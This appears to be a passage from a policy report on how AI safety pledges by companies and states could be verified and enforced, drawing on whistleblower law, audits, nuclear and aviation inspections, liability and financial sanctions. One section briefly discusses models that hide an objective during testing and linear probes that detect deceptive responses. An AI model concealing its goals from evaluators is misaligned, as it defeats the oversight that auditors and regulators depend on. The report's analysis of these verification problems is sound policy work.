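Euro-area governments also had a strong reason to agree to such a rule, because one country's hidden debts could harm the others, but they acted only after a crisis. Greece's figures had proved unreliable in 2004, yet governments were unwilling to give Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, full audit powers. In October 2009 Greece raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%. It paid no fine for misreporting because the EU had no power to impose one until 2011. Greece's borrowing costs rose sharply, though the effect of the false figures is hard to separate from that of the deficit itself.

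An AI treaty could not simply copy this arrangement. No accounting standard covers statements such as "our laboratories manage the risk of losing control of their models", so it would often be unclear whether a report was false, let alone by how much. The rule would work better for questions with a definite answer, such as how many models a state tested before release.

The International Monetary Fund can penalise a member for inaccurate reporting without imposing a fine. In February 2013 it censured Argentina for inaccurate inflation and growth figures, its first censure of this kind. If Argentina had not improved its figures, it could eventually have lost access to IMF loans, then its voting rights and finally its membership. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had overhauled the statistics office. The change of government probably mattered at least as much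 as the threat, but the case shows that a treaty organisation can penalise false reports by withholding benefits. An AI treaty could do the same only if it offered benefits that its members wanted to keep.

### Disclosure from inside

Both European cases came to light within the countries themselves. Spain told Eurostat in May 2012 that its figures needed revising. Salzburg's financial losses became a public scandal in December 2012, but Austria's statistics office did not tell Eurostat about the debt until October 2013. People inside an organisation are often the first to know that a report is false, so the protection they receive affects how likely a lie is to come out.

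#### Employees of AI companies

California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported a violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 bans false safety statements, so employees who report them are now protected too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that employees can now, for the first time, correct their companies' statements about safety frameworks, though only to the authorities. The protection does not cover telling a journalist.

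SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on any investigation and share the reports with directors every quarter.

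A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A successful employee can recover legal fees.

These protections have several gaps. The Institute notes that it is unclear how many employees are covered, and that the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries makes it hard to know whether a danger qualifies. The protections also omit contractors, whom companies often use to test their models. Early drafts included them, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

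Experts disagree about what an employee who suffers retaliation can recover. The Institute says the employee would be entitled to damages, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages and expects further litigation over remedies. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, a negligible amount for a large developer.

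It is too early to say how often employees will use the new protections, but California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about their reports every year from January 2027. New York's AI law has no equivalent protections, but the Institute points out that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and dangers to public health.

#### Officials who keep state secrets

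Officials who know that their government has misreported a secret AI programme would usually be in a much worse position. In the United States, an intelligence employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. An employee who gave the same classified information to a treaty body without permission could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted a public-interest defence. Britain's Official Secrets Act has no such defence either. In China, passing state secrets to a foreign organisation can be punished with life imprisonment.

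Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes despite such laws. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, but it left its own programme out of the annual declarations it exchanged with other members from 1987. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, but Russia faced no formal penalty.

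That same year the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Russia had been developing new nerve agents while it negotiated a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities jailed him and put him on trial for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994.

These cases show that a government cannot count on keeping a false report secret. But the Soviet programme had run for more than 15 years before Pasechnik defected, and the other parties to the convention could not have relied on anyone taking that risk.

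Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, proposed a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons under which each state would pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. An AI treaty could include a similar clause. Other governments could easily check whether a state had passed the law, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the state's officials trusted it enough to report violations.

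## External auditors

Employees who speak out take a personal risk, so a treaty would be safer if it did not depend on them. External auditors could do much of the same work routinely. These are people or bodies independent of the pledging party, with access to check its claims against its conduct.

No American law in force requires AI developers to undergo an external audit of how they manage catastrophic risks, while international inspectors have checked governments' nuclear material and their aviation regulators for decades.

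An auditor of a safety pledge could have three tasks:

- **Filing:** checking that the party published what it owed, on time and with the required contents.
- **Compliance:** checking that the party's conduct matches its pledge.
- **Adequacy:** checking that the pledge would reduce the risk enough if the party kept it.

Suppose a state pledges to test every AI model its agencies use. Anyone can confirm online that it published the pledge. Compliance is harder to check, because an auditor needs the agencies' test records. To judge whether the tests are good enough, the auditor also needs a standard to compare them against.

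### Audit duties in American law

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in the same round of changes that cut the law's fines, according to the California State Assembly committee analysis. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, complains that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

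Illinois's annual audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

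The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Because the law obliges developers to follow their own frameworks, the audit covers whether the developer followed its framework as well as whether it filed one. The auditor need not judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer with a very weak one could still receive a clean report.

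The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. It is less clear whether state officials will receive a redacted copy, as the engrossed bill provides, or the full report, as the National Law Review says.

California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, under AB 1405, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI rules. They may not review their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations. Hiring one may help a developer that is later sued over harm from its model, because a court can treat the audit as relevant, though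 not conclusive. Newsom has since ordered officials to publish the criteria for this tier by May 2027.

On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards and require independent verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Auditors could then check whether a framework is adequate by the state's standards, as well as whether the developer follows it. These are only proposals, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators cannot introduce bills on them until the legislature returns on 7 December.

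Europe is somewhat ahead on external auditing. The EU's Code of Practice calls for independent evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself as part of enforcement.

Almost all the evidence about companies' frameworks therefore comes from a period without mandatory audits. This makes the evidence easier to apply to states, since a treaty without auditors would leave them in much the same position as the companies have been in so far. If Illinois's audits improve compliance after 2028, that result would apply only to treaties with auditors.

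### How a compliance review would work

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework. They leave adequacy for separate reviews. A thorough compliance review would have four main steps:

1. Choose the reviewers. Large accounting firms have experience of compliance work and of handling sensitive information but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths, so a company could hire one of each.
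2. Turn each commitment into items that a reviewer can check. If a company promises to keep its safety analysis accurate after a model's release, the items might include two named staff who monitor the analysis and a meeting after each release.
3. Test a random selection of these items against the evidence. Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company intends to work. Internal reports, staff interviews, system logs and the models themselves show more of what it does.
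4. Report the result, with more detail for the board and regulators than for the public.

Vague commitments are a problem at the second step. Homewood and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. No reviewer could find a breach of this, so an auditor cannot make up for the hybrid design letting parties promise very little.

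An audit can give a misleading result even when the commitment is clear. Auditors want to keep their clients, and employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation or legal trouble. Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Governments similarly worry that inspectors could expose military and commercial secrets.

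### Evaluators whom companies invite

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has started to carry out its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six members and that its access excludes user data, legal information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories defined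 beforehand.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met its weaker promise under the White House Accord.

The timing of access matters as well as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the attack did involve models that OpenAI was still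 testing.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. METR investigated that attack using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Newsom's advisers suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would relieve some of this pressure.

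The public may learn more about adequacy from these arrangements than from Illinois's audits, because METR can assess how dangerous a company's models are, whatever is in its framework. But the companies chose the evaluators and agreed the terms, and no law stops them from ending the access. A state that invites inspectors under a treaty it can leave would be in a similar position.

### Nuclear inspectors

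The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member without recognised nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and let the agency verify the declaration.

Much of the work resembles accountancy. For a given facility and period, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

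`MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE`

`PB` is the measured starting stock, `X` is what came in, `Y` is what went out and `PE` is the measured final stock. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships 20 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and they must decide whether measurement error could explain it. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb.

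#### North Korea's declaration

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The results indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented.

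The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but they could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs then showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. The agency asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June. The agency never established how much plutonium North Korea had made.

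A state can have an external auditor, which can catch it in a false report. But catching North Korea did not make it cooperate, and detection deters states only when serious consequences are likely to follow.

#### What the inspectors missed

Safeguards originally focused on material that states had declared. Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while accepting inspections, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it.

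Inspectors still need leads. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements, describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then inspected and found that Iran had broken its obligations. An AI inspectorate could likewise miss secret work if it checked only the laboratories a state had listed.

Safeguards are unsuitable as a direct model for two further reasons. First, the treaty itself sets the pledge to make no nuclear weapons, so inspectors never have to decide whether a state promised enough. Second, the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only at civilian facilities they choose to offer. The states whose AI pledges would matter most therefore have little experience of the inspections other countries must accept.

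### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation. It began with voluntary assessments in 1996. Its members then agreed to regular, mandatory audits of every state, which started in 1999. Within about six years ICAO had audited roughly 180 states, nearly all its members at the time.

Auditors use a standard list of questions about a country's aviation laws, the qualifications of its inspectors, its licensing of airlines and pilots, and its response to safety problems. The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions answered satisfactorily. The average in recent years has been a little under 70%, but scores vary greatly between countries. ICAO now monitors states continuously and sends auditors where it thinks the need is greatest, so some published scores are based on fairly old visits.

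A bad audit result can have consequences, as it did for Thailand. After an audit in early 2015, ICAO raised a "significant safety concern" about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December, which prevented Thai airlines from adding American routes. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, after Thailand had reorganised its regulator and recertified its airlines.

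The audit carried no fine, but other governments used its findings to decide which airlines to admit, which gave Thailand a strong commercial reason to improve.

High scores do not guarantee good technical judgement. The United States scored about 90%, yet its regulator approved Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing and did not fully understand the flight-control system involved in both crashes. AI auditors could similarly confirm that a government has a law, a budget and trained staff but miss that the staff have misjudged a particular model.

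Aviation is still the more useful precedent for a state that keeps its AI pledge by regulating private developers. ICAO checks whether each government has a working system for inspecting aircraft, rather than inspecting every aircraft itself. A government may depart from an ICAO standard, but it must notify the organisation of the difference so that other governments know which rules it does not apply.

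### Expert review under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement's expert reviews are closer to what a hybrid AI treaty would need because they deal with pledges that states wrote themselves. Governments nominate the experts, who cannot review their own country. Some reviews include a visit, while others rely only on documents.

The experts check whether the report follows the common rules, consider the country's progress towards its pledge and identify where its reporting should improve. They can question an emissions estimate or ask for missing data. However, the rules governments adopted in 2018 forbid the experts to review whether a country's pledge or domestic policies are adequate. If a country promises to limit the rise in its emissions to 20% and they rise by 15%, the experts can confirm that it is on track but cannot say that it should have promised more.

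The table compares these arrangements by task.

| Arrangement | Filing | Compliance | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | State can check | No routine audit | No required check |
| Illinois from 2028 | Annual audit | Annual audit | Not a required part of the audit |
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspectors check | Inspectors check | Treaty sets the pledge |
| Aviation audits | Auditors check | Auditors check | Auditors apply common standards |
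| Paris Agreement | Experts check | Experts consider progress | Rules forbid it |

Illinois's auditors will have far better access to evidence than the experts who review governments' climate reports under the Paris Agreement, but neither group has to judge whether the promise was worth making. Both states and companies have had stricter auditors when someone other than the audited party set the standard.

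### Could inspectors check AI pledges?

Nuclear and aviation audits work because inspectors have something definite to check, states have agreed on standards and consented to the audits, and states that refuse or fail them can lose something valuable. These conditions hold only partly for AI.

Inspectors could count advanced chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would have more trouble verifying claims about what a model will do. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which hides an objective during testing can produce the same results as a model with no hidden objective. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

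Seth and Sankarapu recommend giving evaluators access to models' internal workings. Evaluators could then use techniques such as linear probes, which are simple statistical tools that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They add that outside evaluators usually lack this access, and that such methods are not yet mature enough to be relied on alone. A pledge to run specified tests and publish the results would therefore be much easier to audit than a pledge that no model has hidden objectives.

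States have not agreed on standards for auditors' tests. The signatories of the Paris Declaration on AI plan to develop a common framework for evaluating models, which could eventually provide them. Without that framework, each state would define success for itself.

Consent is probably the greatest obstacle. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' confidential information. Inspectors who examine AI laboratories closely might also learn valuable secrets, including how to build better models. A party can also withdraw its consent later. In August 2022 Russia stopped American inspections under New START, a treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, and it suspended its participation the following February.

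Other states can sometimes press a state to accept inspections by withholding supplies it needs. Since 1992 the main nuclear suppliers have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to states that are not recognised nuclear powers unless they accept international safeguards on all their nuclear material. Access to advanced AI chips could be made conditional in the same way, though this would not work against the United States, which controls much of the supply.

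### Intelligence as a substitute for inspectors

States can also check on one another without permission. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989.

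Arms control treaties have made satellite monitoring easier. Under START I, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites. An AI treaty could likewise protect satellite observation of data centres. The images would help other states find large facilities and estimate their electricity use, but would not show which safety tests took place inside.

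Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, recruit officials and break into computer networks. Companies have no lawful equivalent. They can test one another's released models and hire each other's staff, but stealing a rival's internal safety reports would be a crime. Powerful states may therefore be better placed than companies to discover that another party has broken its pledge.

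This advantage is very uneven, because small states have few satellites or spies and would often have to trust a larger ally's claims, which can be badly wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States asserted that Iraq had active chemical and biological weapons programmes. UN inspectors in the country had found no evidence of them, and searches after the invasion found none.

Spying can also make inspections harder to negotiate. In 1999, news reports revealed that American intelligence had used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A state considering AI inspections would have reason to fear the same. A government that learns by spying that a rival has misreported its AI programme may say nothing, because publishing the evidence could reveal its source.

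## Liability and investor scrutiny

AI developers also face pressure from injured people and investors, who can act without a regulator. Anyone injured by a model can sue its developer, and investors can sell their shares or charge more for loans. States are much harder to sue and have no shareholders, though they borrow from private lenders. The importance of this difference depends on how much lawsuits and investors push companies towards safety.

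### How a framework can become evidence

SB 53 gives injured people no right to sue over a broken framework. But they can still bring ordinary claims, and the framework can help them prove their case. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that:

1. the developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care;
2. the developer did not take that care;
3. this failure caused their injury;
4. the law allows damages for that kind of injury.

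If a developer skipped a promised test for biological weapons risks and a criminal then used the model to make a toxin, the victims could cite the developer's safety framework to show that it foresaw the danger and considered the test practical. California courts let juries treat a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but breaking such a rule does not prove negligence by itself. The victims would also have to show that the test would have prevented the attack, which may be the hardest thing to prove.

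Voluntary promises can be evidence too. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's view of best practice, which may go beyond what regulators require. A promise made only in that policy is not subject to SB 53's penalty for breaking a mandated framework, but an injured person could still present it to a jury.

Liability gives developers another reason to write vaguely. Saying nothing is also risky, because a claimant can use rivals' frameworks to show which precautions are normal in the industry.

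### Injury claims against developers

Most injury claims so far concern chatbots' effects on individual users, not catastrophic risks. They include:

- Garcia. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.
- Raine. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025. They later alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on how ChatGPT should handle conversations about suicide.
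- Adams and Soelberg. Two lawsuits blame ChatGPT for feeding the delusions of a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside his mother's estate's case in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.
- Carrier. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over the suicide of her 24-year-old daughter, who had allegedly expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times.

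At least 18 related lawsuits were part of a coordinated California proceeding by June, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more in October. No court appears to have found OpenAI liable in any of these cases.

Some of the lawsuits also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch a day before Google presented a rival model. If the claimants win on that point, liability would make it more expensive to give in to the competitive pressure that has also weakened safety frameworks.

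A case from October 2026 shows how a company's published rules can be used against it. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from the medication that controlled her seizures. Their lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models' behavior. The Model Spec lets users override its guidance on medical advice but not its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to set a firm limit and chose not to set one for medicines. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. The company had not yet answered in court.

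A claimant could make the same argument about a frontier AI framework, although the Model Spec is not one. If a developer promises to halt work over biological weapons but only to "consider" safeguards against cyberattacks, a victim of a cyberattack could ask why the developer made a weaker promise about that risk.

#### Harm too large to pay for

Liability works less well for the catastrophes that frameworks are meant to prevent, because a company can't pay more than it has. Its expected payment is at most:

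`p × min(H, A)`

Here `p` is the probability of the catastrophe, `H` is the harm it would cause and `A` is what the company could pay. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If a company with that much money and no other assets to sell ran a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $2 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $2 billion, but the company's expected payment would be only about $132 million.

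Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Securities claims

Under American law, investors can sue a company that misleads them with a material statement, meaning one where there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors who rely on the general rule against securities fraud must also prove that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless. The rule for public share offerings is stricter, and buyers can sue the company without proving intent if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a material falsehood.

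Liability to public shareholders became relevant to AI developers only recently. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. OpenAI remains private. Fraud rules cover private share sales too, but a public listing creates many more potential claimants.

Securities damages can be far larger than SB 53's fines. Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $73 because investors discovered a material falsehood in the registration statement, and every buyer claimed, the damages could reach $9.8 billion. The company could reduce them by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Even so, a securities claim could be many times the roughly $250 million in other losses that was enough to deter the developer in the earlier example from lying about a test to gain $50 million.

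Vague promises also protect companies from investor lawsuits. Courts usually dismiss claims over general statements such as "we take safety seriously", because reasonable investors do not rely on them. Detailed warnings protect companies too. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. Investors who read that warning would struggle to claim that a later failure surprised them.

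Specific statements about the past carry more risk because a court could check whether they are true. For example, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

No investor appears to have sued yet over a frontier AI framework, but safety statements have cost companies money in other industries. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

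### Do investors reward safety?

Securities law prohibits companies from deceiving investors, but a company can honestly tell them that it has chosen speed over safety. Investors may or may not object to that choice.

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI. It also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors therefore have a financial reason to want the whole industry to be careful.

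*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the returns on its safety spending as unclear and said that new models drive its revenue. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which also quotes Anthropic's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". An investor who believes that warning has a reason to prefer fewer safety measures at Anthropic, or more at its rivals.

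#### What happened to valuations

Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 offers a rough test of whether investors penalise a weaker safety policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the earlier policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A funding round that month valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By early June it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026). Its revenue was growing extremely fast, so the higher valuation does not show that investors welcomed the weaker policy, and the growth hid any penalty they did impose.

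The evidence on safety failures is similar. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI was reportedly still seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though nobody knows what it could have sought otherwise. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

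Investors reacted more visibly to the prospect of a slowdown. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, an index of chip companies fell 6% and SpaceX fell 2.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. The executives had warned of serious dangers at the same time, so investors may have been partly reacting to those warnings. But chip and equipment suppliers fell the most, which suggests that investors mainly feared lower spending.

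Debt may add to the pressure for speed. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said AI companies' leases, debts and power contracts would remain even if growth slowed. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. A long pause would make those bills harder to pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, just below investment grade, but there is no sign that its safety policy affected the rating.

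#### Who can act on these preferences

Anthropic's public shareholders have little direct control. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust, created to protect the company's public mission, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount its shares. But investors paid more than the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic had originally sought, even though it had disclosed the costs of its safety measures. The founders can therefore keep or abandon an expensive safety commitment regardless of what public shareholders want.

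Private ownership does not explain why frameworks weakened. Google, Meta and Microsoft had public shareholders throughout the period Zhu studied, and each loosened at least one commitment. If investors were a strong force for safety, these companies would probably have done noticeably better than privately owned ones.

States have no shareholders demanding safety, but this does little to weaken a treaty. The absence of securities claims matters more, since such claims could be one of the strongest deterrents against false reports by companies.

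### Claims against states

The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the breach and make full reparation, for example by paying compensation. A state is responsible for the conduct of its government agencies, but usually not for that of a private company unless it directs or controls that conduct. It can still breach its own duties by failing to regulate the company.

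Suppose a state pledges to test every AI model its agencies use, and an untested model then causes a power cut in a neighbouring country. If the treaty required states to keep their pledges, the neighbour could cite the missing test as a breach. Under rules like the Paris Agreement's, the neighbour would have to show that the state had not made a proper effort. The people harmed usually could not bring an international claim themselves. Their government would have to bring it for them, normally after they had tried the other state's courts.

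Even a strong claim needs a court with jurisdiction to hear it. Fewer than half of the UN's members have accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance, many of them with exceptions, and China and the United States have not accepted it. A treaty could require its parties to accept a court's jurisdiction, though some states would then refuse to join.

#### Immunity in national courts

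Injured people can also sue a foreign state in their own country's courts, but sovereign immunity generally bars lawsuits over governmental acts. Many countries do allow claims over a foreign state's commercial activities.

Sovereign immunity barred nearly all of Missouri's lawsuit against China over its handling of the COVID-19 outbreak. Missouri sued in 2020, and in January 2024 a federal appeals court allowed only the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment, which the court considered commercial. China did not defend the case, and in March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion. Collecting the money is difficult because separate rules protect most of a foreign state's property.

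A similar lawsuit over a secret government AI programme would probably fail for the same reason most of Missouri's claims did. A state that sells access to its models would be more exposed to lawsuits, because selling a service is a commercial activity.

#### When states have paid

States can agree in advance to pay for certain kinds of harm. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. The state is also liable for private launches from its territory. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

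The Soviet Union had not joined any comparable treaty on nuclear power stations when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986. The fallout forced farmers across Europe to destroy food, but no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union. An AI treaty could follow the space treaty and make each state liable for damage its developers cause abroad. That would give governments a financial reason to regulate those developers well.

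### The Financial Action Task Force's grey list

Investors can also put pressure on states, most clearly over financial crime. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets 40 standards for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts, mostly from other governments, assess whether each country has the required laws and whether they work in practice. If a country does not correct serious weaknesses in time, FATF members can put it on a public "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan. A harsher "black list" includes North Korea and Iran.

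The FATF's grey list works mainly because banks have their own legal duty, enforced by states, to assess the risk of doing business in each country. EU law, for example, requires extra checks on business involving countries on the EU's high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's. These checks cost money, so some banks charge more or withdraw. The grey list can therefore affect a country even though it carries no fine and the FATF has no enforcer above states.

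The pressure can lead to real changes. Pakistan joined the list in 2018 and left in 2022 after completing 34 agreed actions, including stronger measures against terrorist financing.

#### How much capital is at stake

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates the effect of gray-listing on investment using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Gray-listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. Kida and Paetzold therefore used a machine-learning method to choose which of many economic and political characteristics to control for.

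"The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows", a 2021 IMF working paper, found that grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For an economy of $400 billion, about the size of South Africa's when it joined the list in 2023, that would be around $30 billion a year.

The figure is probably less certain than it looks, because the method can control only for measured characteristics. A hidden financial scandal, for example, could both scare off investors and lead to a listing. A 2016 study of international bank payments by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The two studies measure different things, but both suggest that listing has a financial cost.

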